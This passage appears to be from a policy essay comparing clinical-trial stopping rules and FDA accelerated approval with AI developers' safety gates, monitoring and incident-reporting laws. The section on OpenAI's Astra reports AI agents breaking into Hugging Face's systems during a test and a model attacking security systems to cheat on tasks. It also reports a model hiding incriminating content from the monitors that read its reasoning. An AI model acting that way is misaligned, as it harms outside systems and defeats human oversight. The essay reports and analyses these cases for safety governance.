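A common rule in early cancer trials shows how such a gate works. Researchers give a dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, researchers try the same dose on three more, and raise it only if none of those reacts badly. Otherwise they stop raising the dose. If p is the chance of a severe reaction, the chance of moving to a higher dose is

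(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term covers the case where none of the first three patients reacts badly, and the second covers the case where one of them does but none of the next three do. If half of all patients react badly, researchers go on only 17% of the time. They go on 91% of the time if one in ten does, and almost always if one in 1,000 does. The rule protects patients against common harms but not rare ones, which is why later trials are larger and monitoring continues after approval.

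In a large phase 3 trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the drug, so an independent committee of doctors and statisticians compares the groups at planned intervals. The researchers write down in advance what result would justify stopping. One strict rule is to stop early only for a difference that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times, which limits the false alarms that come from checking the results repeatedly.

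The Women's Health Initiative set a limit for breast cancer in advance, and its trial of combined hormones crossed that limit in 2002. The increase in cases was far too small for any one doctor to notice. A preset rule can therefore catch a harm spread thinly across many people, if the trial has a comparison group and someone has named the harm beforehand.

After a drug is approved in the United States, its maker must tell the FDA about any serious, unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning about it. The FDA can also order new studies and search insurers' records through its Sentinel system.

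### Approving first and confirming later

Since 1992 the FDA has also run accelerated approval, the scheme that comes closest to releasing a product first and confirming its value later. The agency approves a drug for a serious disease based on improvement in a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm that benefit.

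In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Edward Cliff and colleagues examined 46 early approvals for cancer that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017 and that could be followed for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed a clinical benefit in 20 cases (43%). In 19 cases (41%) the drug improved neither survival nor quality of life, and seven (15%) had no results yet. OncLive reports that 57% failed to show a benefit, but that figure includes the unfinished trials. Among the trials with results, about half showed a benefit.

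The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine drugs kept their approval without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Ten approvals were withdrawn. Over the longer period to 2023, 60% of conversions again relied on surrogate measures. According to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, the FDA gives up much of its leverage over a manufacturer when it converts an approval.

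Much of the delay is planned. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017, and found that the FDA had allowed a median of 49 months for the confirmatory trials. By the end of 2020, 16 of the drugs had not gained regular approval. Of those 16, nine had unfinished trials and three had trials that had ended without reported results.

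*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, which covers drugs of every kind, is more favourable. At the end of 2021, 107 early approvals were still waiting for confirmation, but 77 of them were less than 3.2 years old, the median time to conversion. Of the 30 older ones, 22 were on schedule, though 12 of those only by revised dates.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to full approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. According to the study, patients and doctors should treat a long delay as a warning. The same caution seems sensible when an AI company promises to study a feature's effects and publishes nothing for years.

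Bad results don't always lead to action, either. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found eight approved uses outside cancer for which a confirmatory trial had failed. Three of these gained regular approval because other trials succeeded. Only one left the market because of the failure, more than 11 years after approval.

The argument for the scheme is that some patients cannot wait. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* gives the example of pembrolizumab, which the FDA approved early for advanced melanoma and a common type of lung cancer and which has become essential to treatment. Ian Liu, a researcher on the cancer study, told RAPS, a news service for regulatory specialists, that the scheme succeeds in giving patients with unmet needs access to drugs.

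The strength of this defence depends on what other treatments patients have. Suppose a disease has 10,000 new patients a year and a new drug has an even chance of working. If it works, it saves one patient in ten. If it doesn't, its side effects kill one in twenty. About 41,000 people get the disease over 49 months, so waiting that long for a trial would lead to about 2,000 avoidable deaths on average, while releasing the drug immediately would lead to about 1,000. Early release is better in this case. But if patients already have a good treatment and the new drug would save only one more in 50, waiting is better, because it would lead to about 400 avoidable deaths while early release would still lead to about 1,000.

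Most people waiting for a new chatbot can keep using the previous version, so the defence is usually weak for them. It is stronger when a model can do something valuable that no earlier one could, such as finding security flaws before attackers do.

In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants early approval. AI companies could usefully copy this rule, because once everyone has the new version, a company can no longer choose at random who gets it first.

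### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI face a problem closer to the chatbot company's, because they want to keep updating their products. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 such devices, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring them. Manufacturers generally lock the software after clearance or authorisation, because a significant change would normally need a new submission.

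A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree with the FDA on certain changes before making them. The agency first discussed the idea in 2019, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* dates the formal guidance to December 2024. As *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* explains, the plan has three parts: a description of the permitted changes, a protocol with criteria that each change must meet, and an assessment of benefits and risks.

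The maker of Fibresolve, an AI tool that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The maker had to test it on patients whose data was not in the training set, and to check that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

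Keeping the original targets prevents the gradual decline that can occur when a company compares each version only with the last one. A plan with a fixed limit on sycophancy would probably have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the plan's writers would have had to anticipate the problem.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes that these plans cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI. Such a plan suits a diagnostic tool with one job much better than a general chatbot whose next version may have abilities nobody has listed.

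Manufacturers also have to find out how a device performs once hospitals are using it. Dolin and colleagues claim that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for this, a figure that comes from an earlier review. It matches the result in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), in which Muralidharan and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices and found that 9.0% contained a prospective study for surveillance after release.

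That finding is narrower than the one Dolin and colleagues report. A manufacturer may have a plan that the public summary doesn't mention, or may monitor its device without a prospective study. The 9% therefore measures only what the public can see, and the share of devices with some form of monitoring is probably higher. The result is still poor, because a hospital choosing between two tools would usually learn nothing from these summaries about how either maker plans to check its product.

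The official reporting system does little to fill the gap. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* points out that surveillance of AI tools in radiology concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths. A slow decline in accuracy fits none of these categories. *AEGIS* makes the same criticism of the FDA's database of adverse events. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of harm for only 5.2% of devices, but this figure offers little reassurance because doctors cannot easily tell when software has contributed to a missed tumour.

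### OpenAI's gates for Astra

OpenAI added new gates in 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later.

OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The new system checks far more of this activity and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Monitoring an activity adds roughly 20% to the computing power it requires.

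OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. With suitable tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never tried it.

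This is a large improvement on a fault OpenAI already knew about. The company doesn't give the number of tests in its announcement. If there were 100, the fault's true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds evidence from more than 54,000 simulated tasks like those its staff give the company's coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Monitors that read this reasoning might flag Astra less often partly because it contains less evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try.

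OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in steps. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. A few days is long enough to discover that a model breaks rules or that its safeguards interrupt legitimate work, but far too short to detect harm that develops slowly.

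Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the gates to training by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities can emerge unpredictably in AI models.

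According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

The automatic pause resembles a trial's stopping rule because OpenAI sets it in advance, so it doesn't depend on how anyone feels at the time. The veto is a weaker safeguard than an independent monitoring committee because its holders include the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, who all work for the company and may want the model to succeed.

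In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases can work yet. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies could end up with official approval for what they were already doing. He also thinks that a rule which blocks only dangerous deployments may take effect too late. OpenAI's rule partly meets the objection about timing because it applies during training. The first objection is harder to answer, and OpenAI more or less concedes it by describing safety cases as an aspiration.

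### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. METR evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

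Critics told NPR that the access falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

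These limits matter because staff knew about some of OpenAI's earlier faults before any formal measure showed them. For example, testers felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but an outsider who saw only the favourable A/B test would have missed that.

The terms for publication are better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use,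 but less so for a finding that users are becoming dependent on the product.

A clinical trial's monitoring committee sees the results while patients are still taking the drug, and its usual job is to recommend whether the trial should continue. OpenAI's assessors will mainly investigate and report, which should make the company's claims easier to check, but its executives still decide whether to stop.

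### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate, and they generally planned to test models during training, before release and after release.

Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from broad release because hackers might misuse it, but gave selected organisations access so they could look for flaws in important software, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model with certain dangerous abilities.

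A company can change rules it wrote itself. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. Drug researchers can also amend a trial's stopping rules, but they normally need approval from an ethics committee and often from the regulator.

Google researchers have proposed something closer to the medical model for health products. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) want clinicians and developers to set numerical pass marks for each stage, based on the product's risk. Before full release, a developer could run a silent trial, in which the AI works in the background without affecting care, followed by a pilot or a staged rollout. They think monitoring complaints and serious incidents is unlikely to be enough, and would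 ideally track users' health as well. They recognise that the necessary data are scattered among organisations that may be unable to share them.

### Supplement or concession

For most faults, these gates supplement iterative deployment rather than show its limits. OpenAI still releases models in steps and learns from their use, and testing before each release makes that step less dangerous. The company's 2025 statement had already allowed for such precautions.

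OpenAI's case for iterative deployment assumed that a system first affected the outside world at public release, and that the developer learned how it behaved from that release. The Hugging Face break-in harmed an outside company before any release decision, so a learning loop that starts at release would have started too late. This supports the argument that danger can begin while a model is still inside the company. OpenAI has now made a concession about the most capable models, writing in a 2026 statement on AI policy that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Read strictly, that sentence requires a developer who lacks evidence to wait, as drug approval does. Brundage was asking for roughly the same thing when he objected to the company's account of GPT-2.

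The company's latest proposal goes further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models exceed agreed capability limits, because a laboratory that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals. It has left open where the first limit should be and what a developer would have to show to go beyond it.

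The new gates mostly cover hacking, dangerous requests and models that exceed their instructions. None of the main safety results OpenAI announced with Astra addressed whether months of use make people lonelier or less skilled. For slow, diffuse harms like these, OpenAI still depends almost entirely on what it can learn after release.

### Duties to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with both laws. It covers released models, as well as internal models for some risks of evading oversight.

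| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
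| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who sees the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases; the public gets only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 |
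| In force | Since August 2025 for new models, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |

California may soon ask for more. In November 2026 it published recommendations that include baseline safety standards, but Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that neither the recommendations nor two related proposals had become law.

The two laws would treat a teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot differently. It could count as a serious incident under the EU's definition, which includes a death to which an AI system led "directly or indirectly", but the developer would first have to accept or reasonably suspect that its model had played a part. In California it would usually not count. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage,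 in a single incident, and a chatbot that gives harmful advice is not necessarily out of human control.

A slow harm could qualify under the European definition, which sets no limit on how long an injury may take to appear. But the deadlines in the code start when the developer learns of its model's involvement. If an injury takes two years to appear and another three to trace, a company can report it five years after the model's involvement and still meet the deadline.

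A diffuse harm would almost never qualify under either law. Suppose again that a chatbot leads 200,000 more people a year to seek treatment for anxiety. Few of those cases would be serious enough to count individually, nobody could say which ones the chatbot had caused, and there would be no single incident. For companies to detect such a harm, a law would have to require them to compare groups of users on a fixed schedule and report the results, even when nothing seemed to have gone wrong.
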